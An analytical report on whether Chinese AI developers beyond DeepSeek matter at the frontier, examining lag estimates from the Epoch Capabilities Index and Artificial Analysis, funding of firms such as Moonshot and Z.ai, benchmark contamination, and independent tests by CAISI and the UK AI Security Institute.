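# Are Chinese AI Developers Beyond the Leading Labs Significant Competitors at the Frontier?

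## The claim and the companies it is about

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built most of the world's most capable AI models. More than a dozen Chinese companies also build large models, including start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and established technology groups such as Alibaba and Tencent. Analysts disagree about how much the Chinese companies matter at the frontier. Some think most of them hardly matter because they trail the leaders and cannot close the gap, and that DeepSeek is at most a partial exception. Others think the field is deep and changing, and that any of several companies may come near the American leaders. The disagreement affects people who write scenarios or design war games about the future of AI, because they have to decide which companies to include.

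The frontier means the most capable models that exist at a given date. Companies usually have unreleased models, so a developer three months behind the best released model may be further behind the best model that exists. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were the most capable released models in July 2026.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The American leaders keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access. Most Chinese developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, though running them can take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is too big for a single Nvidia DGX B200 server, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

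Compute is the processing power a developer needs to train models, run experiments and serve users. It comes from specialised chips, especially Nvidia's, and the United States began restricting China's access to the best of them in 2022. Distillation means training a model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one, which can give it some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Developers can prepare a model for a well-known benchmark, so a high score may overstate how well the model handles ordinary work.

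### How R1 drew attention to China

In November 2025 Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who writes about open models, guessed that most people who followed AI loosely had known of no Chinese lab at the start of that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). DeepSeek changed this within weeks. In December 2024 it had published V3, a general-purpose model that largely caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes the response to V3 as muted, because OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which was mostly weaker than OpenAI's o1 but on many tasks beat everything except OpenAI's reasoning models.

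DeepSeek's app topped the App Store, technology shares fell, and American politicians warned of losing to China. The Chinese press was jubilant. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* quotes a Daily Economic News headline about Silicon Valley's shock, and the founder of a well-known game studio who thought the achievement would shape China's destiny.

In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that much of this was an accident of presentation and timing. People compared the roughly six million dollars of computing used to train V3 with the entire budgets of American labs. The app was free and displayed the model's reasoning, which was new to most users. R1 also arrived just before a series of American releases, when training a reasoning model was still cheap. Mowshowitz writes that within two weeks it was clear the American labs remained ahead, and he puts DeepSeek about eight months behind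 at the time. But he also thinks that R1, despite being behind, forced other labs to show their models' reasoning and to bring releases forward.

R1 also changed what other Chinese companies did. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* that some of the labs now releasing strong models began their efforts only after R1, and that many Chinese companies needed only six months to come close to the best open models.

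### The claim in four premises

In its strongest form, the case for disregarding most Chinese developers runs like this:

1. Most Chinese developers trail the frontier by a margin that matters.
2. A shortage of chips, and reliance on American models to copy or distil, keep them there.
3. A developer that trails does not affect the outcome of the race.
4. Scenarios and war games can therefore leave such developers out, with DeepSeek as the possible exception.

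Premise 1 is about the present, and premise 2 extends it into the future. Someone could accept both and still reject premise 3, which links capability to importance. The exception for DeepSeek also needs a defence that the premises don't supply. If DeepSeek also trails, the rule that trailing developers don't count would exclude it, so the exception must rest on something other than its rank.

The claim seems to have no single source, and different writers make parts of it with different degrees of conviction. The closest to a full statement is a November 2024 comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The State of Chinese AI*. Gwern accepted that smugglers had brought many chips into China, perhaps hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100s, but thought them too scattered to matter. Gwern argued that a frontier model needs one owner with a large, well-integrated data centre who will devote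 it to a single training run for three months or more. Companies without such a data centre compete on price by offering small open models, earn almost nothing, and imitate Western products because imitation is safe. In Gwern's view, these conditions, together with nervous investors, founders who may be personally liable for a failed start-up, and political risk, keep the field always "just 6 months behind", and would do so even without sanctions. Gwern added that each step up in scale might make the next imitation harder.

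Gwern called this an extreme bear case made for the sake of argument, and admitted to not necessarily believing it strongly. It makes no exception for DeepSeek, whose models Gwern describes, along with Meta's Llama, as cheap and good for some things. Gwern also suggested that readers check in eighteen months whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better. The bear case held up on that check, at least, when the date came in May 2026. DeepSeek had released V4 a few weeks earlier, and its own technical report placed the model three to six months behind the best, an estimate that ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* considered generous.

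Premise 2 has other defenders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains the reasoning. A lab that is short of compute can develop better algorithms and data than its richer rivals, replicate their discoveries, or train on their models' outputs. The last two mainly help it catch up, so only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. In July 2026, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Kimi K3 came out days later. Early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so SemiAnalysis's claim was still literally true. Yet its founder, Dylan Patel, then conceded in remarks collected by The Decoder that a talented small team with strong research had made up for much of the compute deficit, and he pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

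Mowshowitz accepts the first premise and a softer version of the second. He judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind the closed frontier, and he thinks distillation is part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. In his view, China has chosen to be a fast follower, quickly reproducing others' advances without originating the next ones, and moving from follower to leader "is a big leap". He doesn't conclude that the followers are irrelevant. He comes closest to the DeepSeek exception in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* (December 2025), which finds that the model is not at the frontier but that DeepSeek's real innovations keep the company "on the map" for now. He also takes other Chinese labs seriously. A few weeks earlier, in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, he called Moonshot's new model the strongest Chinese one by all accounts, but doubted that many people would find a use for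 it.

People more often assume premise 3 than argue for it. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, said on a podcast that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, cited this as a failed prediction. Leahy replied that he had made the remark two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race, and that other actors had since joined it. He therefore no longer holds the premise in that strong form.

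Premise 4 is easier to find as a working assumption than as a published claim. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, gives China a single leading company, the fictional "DeepCent". *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes a war game with four frontier companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. These choices don't prove that the designers think other Chinese companies are unimportant, because a story or game can include only a limited number of characters. *AI 2027* also uses a single invented company as America's leader.

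On the other side, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3 appeared, declared that the American lead was gone. Its main evidence came from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, where Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a web page that users see. That is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement that the model still trailed both rivals overall. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert argues more carefully that distillation contributed relatively little to the model and that Chinese companies have now shown they can do more than follow quickly.

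### Two readings of "the leading labs"

The phrase "Chinese developers other than the leading labs" can mean two things. On the wide reading, the leading labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the claim covers every Chinese company. On the narrow reading, the leading labs are China's own best, and the claim covers only the Chinese companies behind them. Someone who believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot matter but Baidu and StepFun do not would reject the wide claim and accept the narrow one.

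Under both readings, it is hard to settle which companies count. Mowshowitz noted that in July 2026 a preliminary and unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google. Anyone who ruled out Moonshot for trailing the first two would have had to explain why Google still counted. The set of companies in the narrow reading also changes over time. DeepSeek was obscure until V3, and one commenter on the LessWrong post remarked that a correct forecast made before then, that some lab in China would appear from nowhere and do something great, would have sounded absurdly vague.

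The evidence relevant to the wide reading includes measurements of the distance to the frontier, independent tests, and the limits imposed by chips and reliance on American models. The evidence relevant to the narrow reading includes which companies have led within China and whether DeepSeek is a live player, meaning a group able to do things it has not done before. Both readings raise the questions of how a trailing developer can still matter and whom to include in a scenario or a war game, and the final judgement addresses both.

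### The companies

The Chinese developers fall roughly into two groups: start-ups that exist to build models, and larger companies that also run another business, such as shopping, messaging or food delivery. DeepSeek fit neither group at first, and its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. That July, DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above 350 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) takes these figures from a regulatory filing. A second round in October raised $15 billion, nearly twice the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), which cites the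 Wall Street Journal.

Alibaba has invested unusually broadly in the start-ups. By November 2025 it had backed Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Baichuan, according to the blog entropytown (2025), which cites the South China Morning Post. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) provides much of what follows on the other companies, including the rankings on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many models. These details go out of date quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was new in June 2026, and by late November Willison (2026) was comparing it with GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4.

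| Developer | Models | Ownership, funding and position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, R1, V4 | Hangzhou company under Liang Wenfeng's control; two outside funding rounds in 2026, after years on High-Flyer's money |
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce group and investor in several rivals; Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees; Alibaba is a backer; in July 2026 it told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months |
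| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | GLM | Listed company; its market value at times passed HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion) in 2026, on revenue of $106 million the year before |
| ByteDance | Doubao | The company behind TikTok |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | The company behind WeChat; among DeepSeek's largest outside investors and reportedly a shareholder in Moonshot |
| Baidu | Ernie | Search-engine company |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Start-up with Alibaba among its backers; had a model in OpenRouter's top ten in mid-July 2026 |
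| StepFun | Step | Start-up |
| 01.AI | Yi | Start-up |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | Maker of phones and cars; also in OpenRouter's top ten in mid-July 2026 |
| Meituan | LongCat | Food-delivery platform; says that it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese chips |
| Ant | Ling | Payments company affiliated with Alibaba; Lambert named it in 2025 as a possible future leader |

Overlapping investments make it harder to separate the leading companies from the rest. Registration records from November 2026 list Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile, China Telecom and the social network Xiaohongshu as investors in the investment vehicle for DeepSeek's second funding round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). AI Proem's *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* likens the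 labs to departments of one large company, though it grants that this is not literally true. If the comparison were accurate, it would make little sense to pick out the companies that matter.

But shared investors do not mean shared control. China's state-backed AI fund was the only outside investor to receive voting rights in DeepSeek's first round, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek takes outside money for the first time*. Tencent's investment therefore gave it no vote on what DeepSeek builds. Stock market investors also treat the labs as rivals. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Z.ai's shares fell 40 per cent in two days.

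## How the distance to the frontier is measured

Analysts usually express the distance between Chinese and American models in months. For Kimi K3 alone, their estimates range from a couple of weeks to most of a year. Much of this disagreement arises because the estimates refer to different lags and are based on different tests. Models that companies have trained but not released account for some of the rest.

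### Backward and forward lag

The backward lag is how long ago the leaders reached the capability that the follower has now. The forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the capability that the leaders have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) draws this distinction and points out that people who quote a gap usually mean the backward lag. The forward lag is a forecast, so it depends on assumptions about compute, talent and future rates of progress.

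Let L(t) be the leaders' capability at date t, and F(t) the follower's. The backward lag b satisfies L(t − b) = F(t), and the forward lag f satisfies F(t + f) = L(t). If the follower retraces the leaders' path with a constant delay, both lags equal that delay. This holds even when the leaders speed up, provided that the follower later speeds up in the same way. If the follower doesn't, the two lags differ.

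Suppose that the leaders and the follower each gain 14 points a year on some scale, and that the follower is 7 points behind. Both lags are six months. The leaders then release a model 7 points better than their last one. The backward lag is still six months, because the follower's best model still matches the same older model from the leaders. But the follower now has 14 points to make up, which will take a year at its usual pace. The backward lag will start to grow only after another six months, when the follower passes the level from which the leaders jumped. Even when accurate, the backward lag can therefore greatly understate how long catching up will take.

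New models arrive every few weeks or months, so a follower's new model usually scores somewhere between two earlier leading models. The estimated lag is shorter if counted from the release of the better one and longer if counted from the release of the worse one. The alternative is to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the time between the lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they also show whether the gap is growing, but admits that they can hide a sudden change. The date of measurement also matters, because a follower's backward lag is shortest on the day it releases a new model and then grows by a day every day until its next release.

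### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring either lag takes a scale that covers models from different years. Single benchmarks don't last long enough, because once models score close to 100 per cent, a better model has no room to show its advantage. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

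score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The score approaches 100 per cent as capability rises above difficulty, and zero as it falls below. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, justifies this S-shaped curve as the simplest option, since scores should rise roughly in line with capability except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard.

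The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, attributes the slope to how much the questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard separates models near that level very well but gives little information about others, while one with widely varying questions works over a wider range of ability but less precisely.

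The gap in benchmark scores between a follower and a leader depends on the benchmark's difficulty. For example, two hypothetical benchmarks might both have a slope of 0.2, but one a difficulty of 150 and the other 170. A model with an ECI of 157 should score 80 per cent on the easier benchmark and 7 per cent on the harder one, while a model with an ECI of 174 should score 99 and 69 per cent. The gap is 19 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 62 on the harder one. Anyone who averages benchmark scores can therefore make the follower look close or distant by choosing easier or harder tests.

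Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the results of many models on many benchmarks. A model does not need to have taken every test, because other models' results connect the tests it took with those it didn't. Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. A ten-point gain should mean the same anywhere on the scale, but a percentage of an ECI score is meaningless. When Epoch launched the index, it found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

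The index has weaknesses that particularly affect Chinese models. It reduces capability to one number, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes is an oversimplification, so a developer that is strong in one field and weak in another gets a score that doesn't accurately describe its ability in either. Distortions in the benchmarks also distort the index. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are. It also leaves out rankings such as Arena's, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Kimi K3's most impressive result, first place in front-end coding, therefore does not count towards its ECI.

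Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how perfect scores are treated, which is a choice Epoch has to make because the method's curve never quite reaches 100 per cent.

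### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a rival index that many news reports rely on. The index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. According to scaling01, 58 per cent of the weight goes to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. The index does not adjust statistically for the difficulty of each benchmark.

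scaling01 thinks that it works well as a measure of everyday usefulness, since its rankings fit users' experience, but not as a measure of general capability. The two indices mostly agree on which models are better. scaling01 even used the Artificial Analysis score to predict Kimi K3's ECI before enough results were available, and got 158.3, only a point above the score Epoch later gave it. But an index can rank models in nearly the same order as another and still imply a different lag, because the leading models come out so close together. A few points can move the matching American model by several months.

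If trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but scaling01's trend lines for the ECI never cross.

### Estimates of the lag

Every model to top the ECI since 2023 has been American. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. The longest lag probably dates from GPT-4's time at the top of the index, which Epoch AI found lasted about a year. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4's score only in June 2024, almost fifteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4. No model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months, so by the time a developer four months behind matches the leading model, a newer one has usually replaced it.

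In a second Epoch estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. The October 2025 estimate was three months. These figures do not show that China has nearly halved its seven-month average lag, because they cover a different period and different models. Some open-weight models are American, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are not open.

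Edwards and Emberson also put the average gap at eight ECI points. The leaders have been gaining about 14 points a year, so eight points would take them nearly seven months. The lag counted from release dates is shorter, probably because leading models arrive in jumps. If a leader jumps well past the follower's level in a single release, the lag counted from that release is short even though the gap in points is large. The gap in points is more informative about the forward lag, and it suggests about seven months for a follower that improves at the leaders' pace.

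Newer figures cover particular skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity matched the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, has put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, according to NDTV.

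Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 can also be used to compare Chinese developers with one another. The table below compares the release date of each developer's best-scoring model with those of the leading American models that score just above and just below it. The lags are calculated from these release dates and are not Epoch AI's own estimates.

| Developer and model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Backward lag at release |
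|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9 to 5.8 months |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro (August version) | 13 August | 155.2 | 6.2 to 8.0 months |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9 to 8.3 months |
| MiniMax, M3 | 1 June | 147.8 | 9.8 to 11.7 months |

These scores partly support the first premise of the case against Chinese developers. All five trailed, by very different margins, with MiniMax about twice as far behind as Moonshot. The order of the top three is less certain because their ranges of uncertainty overlap. DeepSeek comes third, so its score is no reason to treat it as an exception. The list has no scores for ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, StepFun, Xiaomi, Meituan or Ant, but that doesn't show that their models are weak, since Epoch scores a model only when it has results from at least four benchmarks.

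The figures in the table are less precise than they look. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7. The trend line for leading American models passed the lower figure in early December 2025 and the higher one in mid-April 2026. Uncertainty about K3's score alone therefore gives a range of about three to seven months for its lag.

### Had Kimi K3 caught up?

Kimi K3 led some observers to declare the gap closed or nearly closed. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cites his view that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. It also reports that only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) concluded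 only that the gap was much smaller than people had thought.

scaling01 looked at the same ranking and at the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. That gives a backward lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or five to seven weeks. The trend lines gave 2.9 months. So even the more favourable index did not quite support a gap of a couple of weeks.

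The lag was about three times as long on the ECI. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the first results, which put K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex of February and GPT-5.4 Pro of March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines gave 6.1 months. Epoch's September score for K3 was higher, at 157.3, but K3 still fell between the same two OpenAI models, so the range did not change. K3 had not gained on Fable 5 either, because Fable 5's score had risen by a similar amount, from 160 to 162.5.

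K3 did well at the skills Moonshot chose to advertise. On the 35 benchmarks the company published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and scaling01 found that none of them tested long documents, cybersecurity or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

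scaling01 suspects that Chinese developers have concentrated on the skills that the Artificial Analysis index rewards, since these are highly visible and easy to train for. Other explanations are that catching up is simply easier than leading, and that distillation from American models helped. These explanations are compatible, and scaling01 thinks all of them play a part.

The dispute is partly about which abilities matter. K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Better kernels help researchers run experiments faster. Someone who cares mostly about coding, because it is useful for building the next generation of AI, has reason to give more weight to the shorter lag. But "caught up" was wrong as a description of general capability in July, and later releases widened the gap between K3 and the leaders. Even Google, which K3 had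 passed in July, reached 166 in October with Gemini 4 Argon.

Some claims of a small gap give it as a percentage rather than in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such a percentage is a poor guide to the gap in time. K3's ECI score was also 3 per cent below Fable 5's, yet K3 was about five months behind. A different zero point would also have produced a different percentage from the same results.

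### How long until a Chinese model matches Fable 5.2?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The release increased K3's forward lag but did not change its backward lag.

This rough estimate of the forward lag is extrapolated from Epoch's figures and is not an Epoch forecast. K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model on the September list, scored 157.3, which is 16.7 points short of 174. At 14 points a year, a developer starting from K3's score in July 2026 would need a little over 14 months to reach 174, in late September 2027. That is ten and a half months after the release of Fable 5.2, a forward lag about twice K3's backward lag. Starting from the preliminary score of 155.5, it would take 16 months, and the forward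 lag would be a year.

The forward lag depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year between DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and K3, and at that rate the lag would be 13 months. Moonshot's models gained almost 17 points in the year from Kimi K2 to K3, which would shorten the lag to about eight months. Newer Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4, could shorten it further if they score above K3. The scores for K3 and Fable 5.2 come from different versions of Epoch's index, which adds about a month of uncertainty either way.

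All of these figures assume that Chinese developers improve at a steady pace. If they instead followed the leaders' path five months behind, including the leap, one of them would match Fable 5.2 in April 2027. Whether that is plausible depends on what caused the leap. A better training method might spread within months, but an advantage from having more chips or using AI to speed up research would be harder to copy.

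It is also unclear how much the leaders have sped up. On their earlier trend, they would have reached 174 in April 2027, about five months later than Fable 5.2 did. But 174 was at the upper edge of the range that Epoch's trend allowed for a leading model in November, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since come close, which makes a fluke less likely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these two models as the top of the index.

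Sixteen or seventeen points is a large gap in practice. If five points still meant a doubling of the time horizon, Fable 5.2 could handle tasks about ten times as long as K3 could. However, when Hong tested the top two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use release dates, which understate the American lead if American companies hold finished models back longer than Chinese companies do. For example, if the leader holds a finished model back for four months and the follower does so for one, the lag between the finished models is three months longer than the lag between their releases.

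Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, but its employees had access from 24 February. scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated the model's ECI at 161, roughly level with Fable 5, which the public got on 9 June. Anthropic's staff may therefore have had a model about as strong as Fable 5 three and a half months before the public did, although scaling01 cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described.

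Counting Mythos Preview barely changes K3's backward lag, because OpenAI had already released models close to K3's level in February and March. It changes the forward lag much more. scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reach that level at the end of December 2026, almost nine months after the launch. Counting from February, when Anthropic's staff got access, would add six weeks to each figure.

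scaling01 also argued that K3 looked so strong partly because American companies were holding models back. In July 2026 scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. By late October both companies had released models under those names, scoring 166 and 169. This fits the argument, though release dates don't show when training ended. In early November a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008, as Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days after Linford's report. If the unreleased model was an early version of it, the wait was short.

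Chinese companies also hold models before releasing them, and an accurate comparison has to allow for that time. scaling01 expects the Chinese wait to be shorter, since American companies test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests that this could add a month to the measured lag. That assumption would be wrong for a Chinese developer that kept its best model for its own research, and an index of released models would not reveal this. Outsiders can date Mythos Preview only because Anthropic disclosed when its staff first had access. Without a similar disclosure from a Chinese developer, outsiders know only that the developer had the capability by the release date.

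## What independent tests found

The ECI's lag is calculated from public benchmarks, so it will be too short if Chinese developers prepare their models for those benchmarks more than American developers do. Independent testers can check this with questions that developers have not seen. The two main testers are government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 2026 they estimated that the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the leading American ones, excluding models that no outsider could test. They also found far wider gaps on some tests than on the benchmarks Chinese developers like to report, though contamination is only one possible reason.

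### Contamination and tuning

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Contamination can be accidental, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post and discuss test questions.

A developer can tune a model to a test without having the questions by training it on thousands of similar tasks. Interconnects AI argues that Chinese labs can currently keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index if someone can build matching practice tasks for it. The resulting skill is real but may be narrow. For example, a model trained on short coding problems may not be able to handle a large project.

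A held-out test uses questions the developer could not have trained on. This rules out contamination, but the test reveals tuning only if its tasks also differ in kind from the familiar ones. For example, a model trained on thousands of old contest problems can do well on new ones.

A model may score low on a held-out test because the test is harder than the public ones, even if its public scores weren't inflated. In that case American models will do worse on it too. To show that public benchmarks overstate the ability of Chinese models in particular, testers have to find that Chinese models' scores drop more than those of American models with similar public scores.

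### Two years of a mathematics contest

An early check of this kind used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its organisers write new problems every year, so a model that finished training before 12 February 2025 cannot have trained on the 2025 set. Artificial Analysis gave the 2024 and 2025 problems to the same 19 models. On average, the seven Chinese models scored 21 per cent lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, and the twelve Western models scored 10 per cent lower. The 2025 problems were no harder for people, who did about 4 per cent better on them.

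This fits the suspicion about Chinese models, but it is weak evidence. The p-value is 0.09, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 9 per cent of the time if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. Results also varied widely within each group. Moonshot's Kimi K2-Instruct fell from 69.6 to 49.5, but the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 fell only from 84 to 82, a smaller loss than eight of the twelve Western models had. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 60 per cent of its score, but that was a drop of only nine points, from 15 to 6.

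Two other sets of results did not clearly show the same pattern. In tests by the research group GAIR, Chinese models lost 19.4 per cent and Western models 15.6 per cent. In tests by the evaluation company Vals, Chinese models lost 11.2 per cent and Western models 10.8 per cent. Both sets include many weak models, whose scores are noisy. The contest is also an imperfect held-out test. Several models were released well after February 2025, so their developers could have trained on the newer problems, and some of those problems resembled older ones.

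*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares open and closed models more broadly, measuring the gap on a set of public benchmarks and a separate set of private ones. The public set underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two, although both sets showed much the same trend over time. According to the post, several of the private benchmarks were not fully private, and developers had reported some of the older scores themselves.

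### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test whose questions only a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well.

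CAISI combines the results using item response theory, as Epoch AI does for the ECI, but it fits the model to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope. On CAISI's scale, as in chess ratings, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A gain of 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which raises a 50 per cent chance to 76 per cent.

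V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with margins of error just under 30 points. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro had appeared to match Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

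Three tests account for most of this disagreement. V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 63 for Opus 4.6; 44 per cent on PortBench, compared with 60; and 32 per cent on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard cybersecurity puzzles, compared with 46. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and came within a point of it on the fifth.

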